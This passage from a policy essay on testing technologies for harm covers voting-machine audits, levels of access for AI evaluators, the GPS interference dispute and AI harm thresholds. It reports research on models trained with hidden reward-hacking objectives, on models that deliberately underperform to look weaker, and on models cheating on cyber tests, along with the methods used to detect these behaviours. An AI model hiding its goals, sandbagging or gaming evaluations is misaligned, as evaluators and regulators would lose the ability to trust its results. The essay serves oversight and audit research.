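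According to Government Technology, the teams spent two months on systems from Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. They found serious vulnerabilities in all three. The team that read Diebold's code concluded that one skilled person with brief access to a single machine could plausibly plant software that would spread to other machines and change votes.

The earlier laboratories had received source code too, but they mainly checked it against a list of requirements. The university teams could look for any weakness they thought an attacker might use. Their success is evidence for letting testers choose what to look for, as well as giving them access to the code.

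Bowen withdrew approval of the three systems on 3 August 2007 and immediately reapproved them with conditions. Government Technology reports that counties had to reinstall the software, block unneeded ports and secure their servers. Bowen also limited the use of Diebold and Sequoia touchscreen machines, generally to one per polling place. The limit did not apply to Hart's machines, according to EFF, a digital rights group.

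The vendors objected that the conditions were unrealistic. Sequoia complained that experts had spent weeks in a laboratory with unlimited access to its machines and software, whereas a voter has a few minutes and poll workers nearby. But the state wanted to know about insiders as well as voters, and an insider may have both the code and the time. The criticism is fair when someone treats the findings as the chance of a stolen election, because the review gave good evidence that the weaknesses existed but little evidence of how often anyone would exploit them.

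A fourth vendor, ES&S, missed the deadline for supplying its code. In *More on the California Voting Machine Review*, the security researcher Schneier warned that vendors could avoid embarrassment by stalling if they faced no penalty. Bowen then withdrew approval of the company's InkaVote system. According to an order from the California Secretary of State, the university contract could no longer cover the work by the time ES&S submitted the code, so the state hired another contractor. InkaVote regained conditional approval in January 2008.

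### Seven kinds of access to an AI model

Source code is less useful for understanding an AI model, because the model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights. Testers can ask for other kinds of access, which form a rough ladder:

| Access | Question it can help answer | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What can an ordinary user get the model to do? | Safeguards may block abilities the model has |
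| Version with safeguards removed | What could the model do for someone who got past them? | Doesn't show how hard that would be |
| Reasoning text | How did the model reach its answer, and did it mention being tested? | The text may leave out what mattered |
| Internal activity | Is the model processing something it doesn't write down? | Researchers can interpret only part of it |
| Weights | What could someone do by retraining or altering the model? | The numbers are almost unreadable on their own |
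| Training data | Had the model already seen the test questions? What examples taught it a behaviour? | There is too much for people to read |
| Company records | How does the company use the model, and has it disclosed every test and incident? | The records may be incomplete |

A tester may have a higher level of access without a lower one. CAISI, for example, had the weights of DeepSeek's V4 Pro but couldn't search the model's training data to check whether it included the public test questions.

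The level of access a tester needs depends on the claim being tested. AISI needed a version without safeguards to find out what GPT-6.2 Astra could do to a simulated company network. A tester checking whether a teenager can get dangerous advice from a chatbot should start with the public version, because that is what the teenager will use. Neither test would show how many of a company's internal agents have permission to change its code.

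Company records are the best source for what a maker already knew about its product, as in the case of General Motors' faulty ignition switch. Similarly, Brundage and colleagues note that public information about AI rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or shows whether a company withheld bad results. An evaluator with the model's weights could rerun the test, but would need the company's records to learn about the withheld results.

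### Experiments that varied access

AI researchers have begun to measure how much access helps testers by planting a problem in a model and asking others to find it. The best-known attempt is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere.

Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second program that scores its answers. Marks and colleagues first wrote fictional documents describing 52 flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained a language model on these documents, rewarded it for exploiting many of the flaws, and then trained it not to reveal that it was doing so. The resulting model had a hidden objective, which was to get high scores from the reward model even when this made its answers worse.

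Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with a model that had a hidden objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model inputs and read its outputs, and it did not find the objective.

That result favours deeper access, but it is weak evidence of how much access matters. If access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams failed, there would be a one-in-four chance that it was the team with less access. The fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. Searching the training data was unusually helpful here because the data contained the documents about the flaws. A model that developed a bad objective by accident might have no such documents in its training data.

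Another method that worked doesn't require the model's weights. In a later analysis, researchers who already knew the model's objective had it write the user's side of a conversation, and it revealed information about that objective. They had trained it to keep the secret only when it answered as an assistant. Most public chatbots don't let people try this method.

AISI's experiment with deliberately underperforming models gave less encouraging results for inspecting internals. A separate team had to pick those models out of a set of five. Tests of the models' outputs alone failed when an underperforming model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Linear probes, simple programs that detect a particular pattern in a model's internal activity, did somewhat better, but they sometimes reacted to unrelated behaviour that AISI had trained into the models.

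Retraining was the most effective way to recover hidden ability. After training on a single correct example of the task, the underperforming models consistently showed their full ability. But the same training sometimes improved ordinary models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been holding back. The method is good for measuring what a model can do but less reliable for detecting deception. Testers also need access to the model's weights, or a service through which the developer lets them retrain the model.

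Anthropic has invested heavily in studying models' internals but is cautious about relying on the results. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult and that the team would concentrate on safety work that could prove useful within 18 months. Tools that translate internal activity into text are improving, and Anthropic uses them in some of its monitoring, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. A regulator that obtained a model's weights today could retrain the model, alter it and test it privately, but could not determine its intentions just by inspecting the weights.

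### The EU's power to demand access

The strongest legal right to this kind of access is in Article 92 of the EU AI Act. It allows the AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether a company is complying with the law, if the information the Office has already requested is insufficient. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate risks that could affect the whole EU, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It must consult a board of national representatives first. The Commission's request for access must include its reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing.

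The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask a company for several kinds of access, including an API, source code, the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system while it runs. The Commission can also ask for every level of access that the company gives its employees. The company must not impose technical limits that would seriously impede the evaluation, and the Commission can set a minimum speed for the system.

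The Commission can also require a company to switch off logging of what the evaluators do. Otherwise the company could read the questions in a held-out test. NASA's engineers had a similar worry when they encrypted their tools on Toyota's computers.

The list doesn't mention training data, although employee-level access could include it. Under Article 91, the Commission can also demand documents and other information. Together these powers cover most of the ladder, but an official still has to know what to ask for. If Barr was right about the monitor chip, NASA's broad access didn't include a critical component.

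By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the Commission had used Article 92. In August it sent binding requests for information, but not for access to models. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the AI Office prefers to discuss concerns with a company in "technical compliance dialogues" before using formal powers. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. Nobody yet knows how quickly a developer would grant access or whether it would challenge a request in court.

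### Theft and trade secrets

AI companies have good reasons to worry about such access. A thief who copied the weights of a leading model could run it without safeguards, and the company could not take the copy back. Training methods are also valuable to competitors.

The EU rules address some of these risks. Before appointing an outside expert, the Commission must consider the expert's financial and working relationships with AI companies, including contracts from at least the previous 12 months. It must also assess the expert's information security. Experts must declare their interests and keep what they learn confidential, and a company can object if it thinks an expert isn't independent or qualified.

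These protections depend heavily on the Commission's judgement. The rules on experts don't set a specific technical standard for protecting weights or forbid an expert from joining a competitor later, although the duty of confidentiality would continue. Turning off logging also removes records that could help a company detect theft. A reasonable compromise would be to keep encrypted logs that neither side could read alone unless a breach was suspected.

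Evaluators can often use the weights on the company's computers instead of getting their own copy, much as NASA used Toyota's code, or as embedded evaluators now work inside AI companies. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only some members of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest using AI to summarise material that the company can't safely share directly. Auditors need a way to check these summaries, since errors like those Barr said were in Toyota's answers could mislead them too.

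Trade secrecy is therefore a good reason not to hand out copies, but a much weaker reason to refuse supervised access. Security concerns are harder to dismiss. If the weights are safest on the developer's own computers, evaluators should work there, but they need independent control over the tests and enough technical knowledge to notice if the company gives them an altered model.

### What would settle how much access is enough

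Researchers could repeat Anthropic's experiment on a larger scale and assign access at random. Some auditors would get only the public interface, some the weights, some the training data, and some both the weights and the training data. All would have the same time to examine a mix of models with and without planted problems. Researchers could then measure how much each kind of access improves detection and how many false alarms it causes.

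This would take far more than four teams. If auditors found the problem 50% of the time without a given kind of access and 80% of the time with it, researchers would need about 40 attempts in each group for a good chance of detecting the difference. AI agents could make most of these attempts, and Anthropic has built agents that play its auditing game. Human teams would still need to repeat a sample of the attempts, because people and agents may benefit from different kinds of access.

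Planted problems may be easier to find than accidental ones, so real incidents should serve as a second check. When a serious flaw appears after a model's release, an investigator could work out which kind of access would have revealed it beforehand. If the public interface would usually have been enough, the priority should be more thorough testing. No amount of testing through that interface would have helped if the warning signs were mostly in training data or company records.

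## Who decides how much harm is too much

A tester with full access to a product and no limit on testing still has to decide which results are bad enough to act on. American officials and a wireless company argued about this for more than a decade after the company asked to build a network next to the frequencies that GPS uses. By 2018 they had broadly consistent results from five sets of tests, but they still disagreed about whether the network would be harmful.

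Governments and AI companies are now setting harm thresholds for frontier models, and they face some of the same problems.

### Questions that experiments can't answer

Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory, gave sceptics of testing one of their best arguments in *Science and Trans-Science* (1972). He argued that science can't answer some questions even though they can be asked in scientific terms, and he called these questions trans-scientific.

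One example was low-level radiation. Experiments with large doses had shown how much radiation raises the mutation rate in mice. If the effect shrinks in proportion to the dose, 150 millirems would raise the rate by 0.5%, but confirming this with 95% confidence would take about 8 billion mice. Another was the probability of a catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers could estimate it, but to measure it they might have to run 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years.

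A big enough experiment could answer those questions in principle. Weinberg also included questions about values that no experiment could answer, such as which research most deserves public money. Setting a harm threshold usually raises both difficulties. Nobody can count injuries that are extremely rare or haven't happened yet, and a regulator with a perfect count would still have to decide how many to accept.

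### Choosing which mistake to risk

Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

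A little arithmetic shows why this matters. Let *p* be the probability, given all the tests, that a product is harmful. Restricting a safe product costs *C*, and failing to restrict a harmful one costs *L*. The expected cost of leaving the product alone is *pL*, and the expected cost of restricting it is (1 − *p*)*C*. Restricting it is therefore the cheaper choice when

*p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*)

Two officials can read the same tests, agree that a product has a 5% chance of being harmful, and still disagree about whether to restrict it because they weigh the two possible mistakes differently. Suppose one thinks that missing a real danger would be 99 times as bad as a needless restriction, so she restricts anything with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. The other thinks it would be nine times as bad, so he waits until the chance passes 10%. More testing would end their disagreement only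 if it moved the probability below 1% or above 10%.

Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied in 1956 that scientists should just report the probability and let other people decide what to do. But scientists also make judgements when they work out the probability. Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) describes a study of rats fed dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Pathologists who examined the same liver slides in 1978, 1980 and 1990 counted different numbers of tumours. A pathologist who worries more about missing a cancer risk than about needless regulation may be more likely to count a borderline slide as a tumour.

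The strongest form of the sceptics' view is that nobody can conclude from a test result that a technology is harmful without deciding which mistakes are worse. A government laboratory has to make that decision just as a company does.

This is true, but it weakens the case for testing less than it seems to. A legislature or regulator can openly decide how much harm is too much before the test, as regulators did with limits on phone radiation. The public then knows whom to blame for a bad limit, and testers have much less room to let their own preferences affect the verdict. Blinding can reduce that room further, as when pathologists judge borderline slides without knowing which rats ate the dioxin. For this to work, someone with accepted authority has to choose the threshold, and testers have to be able to measure it. Neither condition held in the dispute over GPS.

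### The network next to GPS

GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, so their signals are extremely faint when they reach the ground. In 2010 LightSquared, a company licensed to provide satellite services on the frequencies just below GPS, sought permission to use them for a nationwide mobile network with about 40,000 ground stations.

The company's licence did not cover GPS frequencies, but transmitters leak some power outside their own band, and receivers pick up some power from outside theirs. A strong nearby transmitter can therefore drown out a faint satellite signal on a neighbouring frequency.

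The FCC, which licenses commercial use of radio spectrum, gave LightSquared conditional permission in January 2011 and told it to work with the GPS industry to study interference. Tests that year found widespread problems, so LightSquared offered to use only its frequencies farthest from GPS. Government testers then found no significant interference with mobile phones but harmful interference with most other general-purpose GPS receivers. The FCC moved to withdraw its permission in February 2012, and LightSquared filed for bankruptcy in May. It emerged in 2015, renamed itself Ligado Networks, and tried again with much weaker transmitters.

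### One decibel or a wrong position

Government testers generally counted interference as harmful if it lowered a receiver's signal-to-noise ratio, the strength of the satellite signal compared with the background noise, by 1 decibel (dB). Decibels are a logarithmic scale on which 10 dB is a factor of ten. If *N* is the existing noise, *I* is the interference, and the signal stays the same, a fall of 1 dB means that

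(*N* + *I*)/*N* = 10<sup>1/10</sup> ≈ 1.26

Total noise has therefore risen by about 26%, and the interference is about a quarter as strong as the noise that was already there.

Most users would never notice a 26% increase in noise. A receiver with 10 dB to spare keeps working until total noise reaches ten times its original level. But there are good reasons to act before a receiver fails. It may need its spare capacity under trees, near tall buildings, or when someone tries to jam it. Other companies may also want to use nearby frequencies, and four networks that each added 26% of the original noise would together double it, lowering the signal-to-noise ratio by about 3 dB.

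Ligado's consultants, Roberson and Associates, instead measured whether receivers still reported the right position. This is closer to what most people want from GPS, but it can miss other kinds of failure. The National Academies' *Analysis of Potential Interference Issues Related to FCC Order 20-48* (2023) points out that Roberson averaged position errors over three minutes. A receiver could briefly lose its signal without changing that average much, and even a brief loss could cause serious trouble for a surveyor or an airport landing system. Some people use GPS only to keep precise time, and they learn little from a test of position.

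There were five main sets of tests:

| Tests | Who ran them | Main sign of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 working group | LightSquared and the GPS industry, on the FCC's orders | Mostly a 1 dB fall |
| 2011 federal tests | Government GPS engineers | A 1 dB fall |
| Roberson, 2016 | Ligado's consultants | Position error |
| Transportation Department, 2016 | US government, with contractors | A 1 dB fall |
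| Spectrum test network, 2016–17 | US government, at Ligado's request | None; it reported several measures without judging harm |

In March 2018 the government's GPS engineers reviewed all five studies and concluded that three were good enough to guide policy, according to the government's web page on the *GPS Adjacent Band Compatibility Assessment*. One of the five was the engineers' own, so they had a stake in the outcome.

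The Transportation Department tested 80 receivers, mostly in a chamber that blocks outside signals at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The power needed to cause a 1 dB fall differed between classes of receiver by 60 to 65 dB, a factor of one million to three million. Some manufacturers had built receivers that filtered out neighbouring signals well, while others hadn't because those frequencies were quiet when they designed their products.

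### Approved but never built

The FCC unanimously approved Ligado's network in April 2020, with strict conditions. Base stations could transmit at no more than 9.8 decibel-watts (about 10 watts), over 99% less than the company had proposed in 2015. Ligado had to leave 23 megahertz between its base stations' frequencies and the GPS band, be able to switch off transmitters quickly, and repair or replace government receivers that its network affected.

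The FCC's rules define harmful interference to a navigation service as interference that "endangers the functioning" of the service. A 1 dB fall doesn't endanger the functioning of most receivers, so the FCC rejected it as a test of harm and gave more weight to measurements of position.

The Defense and Transportation Departments and several other agencies objected. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which manages the government's use of radio spectrum, asked the FCC to reconsider. Congress then asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to say which way of measuring harm was better.

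The National Academies committee reported in September 2022 that neither measure was adequate. It found signal-to-noise ratio more informative because it predicts many kinds of failure. But nobody had linked a 1 dB fall in that ratio to the FCC's definition of harm, and most uses of GPS can tolerate a larger fall. The committee called the 1 dB standard "prophylactic, but conservative".

The committee found that most ordinary, timing, mobile-phone and certified aviation GPS receivers would not suffer significant harm. High-precision receivers, such as those surveyors use, were the most vulnerable. It also found that satellite phones and other terminals on the Iridium network would suffer harmful interference at distances of up to 732 metres from a Ligado user's device. Neither side's measure of harm to GPS would have detected this, because Iridium is a separate system.

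Both sides claimed that the report supported them, Ligado because most receivers would be fine and the Defense Department because some wouldn't. The company dropped a planned trial in northern Virginia that month and never built the nationwide ground network. It sued the government in 2023 and filed for bankruptcy again in January 2025, with a plan to let another company use its frequencies for satellite service.

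### Why more testing didn't end the dispute

Almost everyone could have accepted that Ligado's network would affect a minority of receivers, but they disagreed about which receivers deserved protection. Suppose interference disables three of 20 receivers. The network fails if the rule protects every receiver but passes if it protects only the median one. It may pass under either rule if the regulator assumes that nobody will stand close to a transmitter. The National Academies warned that these disagreements would probably continue even if everyone agreed on the same measure.

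They also disagreed about who should pay. The committee found that every manufacturer could build a receiver that would work well next to Ligado's network. If the law protects existing receivers, Ligado bears the cost of other companies' poor filters, and manufacturers have less reason to improve them. If it doesn't, people who bought good receivers have to replace them because the neighbouring frequencies are being used differently. Military equipment can take years to replace because each new version needs long and expensive certification.

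The Defense Department told the committee that its own tests had found unacceptable interference with military missions, but the department didn't publish the data. The committee discussed the details in a classified annex. The secrecy may have been necessary, but it kept Ligado from publicly challenging what may have been the strongest evidence against its network.

Having the government run the tests would not have solved any of this, because it already ran most of them. In CLARITY-BPA, too, government-funded scientists reached opposite conclusions from the same programme. The GPS dispute lacked a decision, before the tests, about whom to protect and how much. The FCC had the legal power to decide this, but did so only after most of the testing, and other parts of the government refused to accept its decision.

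### OpenAI's definition of "Critical"

The company that builds a frontier AI model often also sets the threshold for unacceptable harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) classifies a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if it meets either of two criteria. The model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity level in many well-protected, important systems without human help, or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

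OpenAI wrote this before any of its models had reached that level, which is when thresholds should be set according to the reply to Rudner. But it left for later how many systems count as "many" and how secure a system must be to count as "hardened". OpenAI decides in advance which scores on its automated tests suggest that a model may have crossed a threshold, but makes the final decision by "holistic judgment". An internal group advises the company's leaders, who can reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them.

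On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold. Its *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reports that Astra had crossed it and describes some of the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 newer flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unreported flaws. In other tests, experts had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke through both.

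This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability. But one browser and one operating system may not count as "many" systems, so another company could have used the same results to declare that the threshold hadn't been crossed. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, although it meant extra work and delay. AISI's later tests of the Astra models supported that choice.

OpenAI also decided how to handle a Critical model. In 2025 it had committed to halting development of any such model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it expected to update its framework before any model reached that level. Astra may already have reached it by 18 August 2026, when Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the framework. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run, but continued smaller-scale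 work. It restarted the large run on 28 August and released Astra on 3 September, two days after declaring it Critical.

OpenAI kept its commitment if the security measures it introduced that August were good enough for a Critical model, and it judged that they were. It also judged that Astra's protections against misuse "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has other safeguards for the attempts that get through, but no outsider had agreed beforehand that 91.5% was enough.

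These internal standards can still stop a release. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet them, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). But outsiders who think a standard is too low can only publish their objections. AISI could report that a model was more dangerous than OpenAI had admitted, but it could not change the rating.

OpenAI has since suggested that companies share some thresholds. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (1 December 2026) reported that the company wanted limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely continuations. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

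A shared number would be harder to reinterpret than a word like "many". But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its published figures with its own internal code, so outsiders can't check them, and its proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

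### The EU counts computation

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations poses a "systemic risk," without first judging the model's abilities. The developer must then test the model for serious risks, reduce those risks, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents.

A common estimate of training computation is

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

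where tokens are the fragments of words that the model reads during training. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained the largest version on about 15.6 trillion tokens. This gives about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, almost four times the EU's threshold but well below the 10<sup>26</sup> that California uses to decide which models its law covers.

The developer can calculate the figure from its records without testing the model's behaviour, and it must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold. It can argue that its model is an exception and, if the Commission disagrees, challenge the decision in the EU's courts. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, including after a warning from the Act's scientific panel.

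The computation used to train a model is only loosely related to the harm it can do. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, and a trained model can become more useful to an attacker by reasoning for longer. A computation threshold is therefore a poor way to decide which models are dangerous, but a reasonable way to choose which ones to examine, which is mostly how the EU uses it. The Commission can change the threshold as technology improves.

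### California counts deaths and damage

California's SB 53 comes closer to defining harm itself. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of several dangers, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack carried out without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control.

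OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a much higher bar, counting harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An AI-assisted attack that killed 500 people would count as catastrophic in California but would not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. OpenAI has other policies for smaller harms, and in May 2026 it published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to address the Californian and European rules. The *Frontier Governance Framework* acknowledges that it and the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

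A developer can't measure deaths from an attack that hasn't happened, so it has to estimate the risk from what the model can do, who might use it, and how well the safeguards work. This is much like Weinberg's reactor problem, except that a reactor's design doesn't change every few months. SB 53 leaves it to large developers to choose the capability thresholds they use to decide whether a catastrophe is possible.

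California's attorney general can sue a large developer for breaking its own published framework or for making a false statement about catastrophic risk. But the law protects some statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. A developer that honestly set its threshold too high might have a good defence, and a citizen who disagreed with that threshold would have to persuade the attorney general to act.

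### A classified American threshold

The federal government has set a threshold that the public can't see. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, told officials to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects the government's most sensitive networks, uses the test to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

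The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) rules out using these provisions to create a licensing system. It also gives nobody a right to challenge the government in court. Officials can share the results with developers, but the order doesn't require them to publish anything.

Officials finished the detailed framework by their 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it, or when companies would use it. CBS News (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September, and there was no sign of publication by early December. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported that in late August an NSA official wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part.

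OpenAI took part in a government review of Astra. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* reports that Sam Altman confirmed the review and called the process productive. The public doesn't know what the reviewers found or whether they asked for any changes.

Companies may also feel less free to refuse than the word "voluntary" suggests. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted the release of a new model at the administration's request in June 2026, before the framework existed. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the administration had also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. It warns that the voluntary system could miss dangerous models if major developers stay out, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too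 short.

Because the NSA director both sets and applies the standard, the Federation of American Scientists wants federally funded research centres to act as outside assessors. Candidates such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory already have technical staff and secure buildings. Government agencies would still make the final decision. But the centres depend on the government, and the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them. They could catch technical mistakes but might be reluctant to embarrass the department.

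### How much needs to be secret

There is a good case for keeping the test questions secret, as with any held-out test. If the NSA built a test of cyber abilities from software flaws that only it knew about, publishing the test would also reveal those flaws to criminals and foreign governments.

The case for hiding the threshold is weaker. A developer that knew the pass mark might train its model to score just below it, much as pollution auditors in Gujarat reported that factories were just below the legal limit. But the government could reduce this problem by changing the questions often and retesting models after release. It could also publish a plain description of the ability that makes a model "covered", the number of models it has tested, and how often outside reviewers disagreed with the result, without telling attackers how to break into anything.

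The order also has developers and officials choose trusted partners together, but it gives no criteria. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish some, because early access to a powerful model could give a company an advantage over competitors. There is little security reason to hide the qualifications a hospital or power company needs to become a partner.

### Which findings an outsider could challenge

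The four thresholds allow very different kinds of challenge:

| Threshold | Could a test show that a model had crossed it? | Who could contest the finding? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's "Critical" level | Partly. A test can show dangerous abilities, but OpenAI interprets words such as "many" | OpenAI's staff and board. Outsiders can publish contrary evidence but can't change the rating |
| EU computing threshold | It doesn't need one. The developer's records show the amount of computation | The developer, before the Commission and then the EU's courts |
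| California's catastrophic risk | No. Tests can only inform a forecast of deaths or damage | The attorney general, in a case against the developer |
| Executive Order 14409 | Yes, but only people with access to the classified test can check | Developers can object or decline to take part. The order gives nobody a right to sue |

The EU's threshold is the easiest to check but probably the least closely related to harm, while California's has the closest relation to harm and is the hardest to check. The same trade-off arose under the FCC's definition of harm. The 1 dB rule was easy to measure but didn't match that definition. A rule about endangering navigation did match it, but people were left arguing over what to measure.

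A threshold should also depend on what happens to a product that crosses it. If a "covered" model only gets a review of up to 30 days, wrongly including a safe model does relatively little harm, so a low threshold makes sense. If the same finding banned the model, a mistake would do far more harm, and officials should demand stronger evidence. Congress should therefore be wary of using a threshold designed for early access to make licensing decisions.

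### Agreeing on the rules before the test

Tests could settle more of these disputes if the people responsible made the contested choices first. In the GPS case, the FCC and the other agencies would have needed to agree on which receivers to protect, how close they might be to a transmitter, and which failures counted. The National Academies committee favoured clearer receiver standards that lasted for a set period. Operators would know they could run a network that respected the standard, and manufacturers would know that receivers meeting it were safe from interference by new networks on nearby frequencies until the period ended.

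For cyber abilities, a regulator could replace "many hardened systems" with a rule that another laboratory could apply. For example, a model might need stricter safeguards if it broke into at least three of five specified types of network, in at least half of its attempts, for less than $1,000 per attempt. The regulator would have to publish its reasons for whatever numbers it chose, including how harmful it thought a missed danger and a needless delay would be, but it could keep the test networks secret.

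A developer or an outside expert who disputed the result could ask a second laboratory to repeat the test on the same version of the model. The regulator would also need to review the threshold on a fixed schedule, because AI models and the defences against them change quickly. At each review it could compare the test results with real incidents. If models above the threshold had caused no more harm than models below it, the regulator would have good reason to choose a different test.

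Some people would still think the threshold was too strict or too lax. If they agreed about what the model could do and disagreed only about how much risk to accept, another test would not settle the dispute. Elected politicians, or officials who answer to them, would have to choose the threshold.

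## Whether governments can build the capacity and stay independent

Elected officials can choose a threshold, but they need people who can measure a model against it. In the United States, much of that work falls to CAISI. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget. The amount has been the same for three fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

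More money would pay for more tests, but it wouldn't stop a government from withholding the results. CAISI had funding and political problems in 2026. AISI has much more funding, but it depends on American companies for access to the models it tests, and on the American government to tolerate that access.

### What the three public testers have to work with

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists funding of £66 million a year (about $88 million), more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. In October 2026 the British government promised it another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Estimates of the gap between AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, vary. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's in July and its staff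 at more than three times.

The EU's AI Office is harder to compare because testing is only part of its job. The European Commission set it up in 2024 and planned for it to employ more than 140 people, including lawyers and economists. In 2025 the office also advertised contracts worth about €9 million for outside technical help with AI safety.

| | AISI | CAISSI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | £66 million a year | $10 million a year | About €9 million in outside contracts, besides its own staff |
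| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of AISI's total | More than 140 planned, for all its work |
| Power to make developers submit to tests | None | None | Yes, with fines |
| Models tested | More than 30 by the end of 2025 | 35 in the comparison it published in May 2026 | None publicly known |
| Publication in 2026 | About 40 posts by late October | Two known model assessments after June | No model evaluations |

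AISI's count of models comes from Longterm Wiki's summary of the institute's own annual review. Such counts are a poor measure of quality, because a tester can put a model through a few hundred questions in an afternoon or spend weeks attacking it. The testers' findings are more informative. Transformer noted that OpenAI's published report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported some privately. Transformer describes its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington, so the problem is probably the number of staff rather than their ability.

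By contrast, the AI Office can demand a model's weights and fine a company that refuses, but it has not yet shown publicly that it could do much to test the model.

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told Congress in July that testing specialists could easily earn more in the private sector, and suggested recruiting them for temporary "tours of duty". If each specialist cost $400,000 a year with overheads, CAISI's whole budget would pay for 25, with nothing left for computing. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend an average of $200 million a year on evaluation.

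A bipartisan House bill, H.R. 9363, would establish the centre in law and give it $20 million a year. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. He proposed that figure in committee but withdrew it because nobody yet knew what the centre would require.

### What a test costs

Most of the cost of testing a model comes from building the tests. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in 2024 that its sets of tests had taken thousands of hours to build, and Zero Energy later took five months and an outside security firm. The computing cost much less. At the typical costs AISI reported, the 23 successful runs by the two Astra models would have come to about $7,000.

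Testing a model that fails can cost more than testing one that succeeds, because a run continues until the model succeeds or reaches its spending limit. Lowering the limit saves money, but a model that would have succeeded with a larger budget then counts as a failure. AISI has warned that cheap tests can therefore make a model look safer than it is, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

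Time is short as well. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs on Zero Energy would have taken about eight days if run one after another. AISI finished them in four, evidently by running several at once, which takes more computers. Staff then have to check how a model got its score, because AISI found models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

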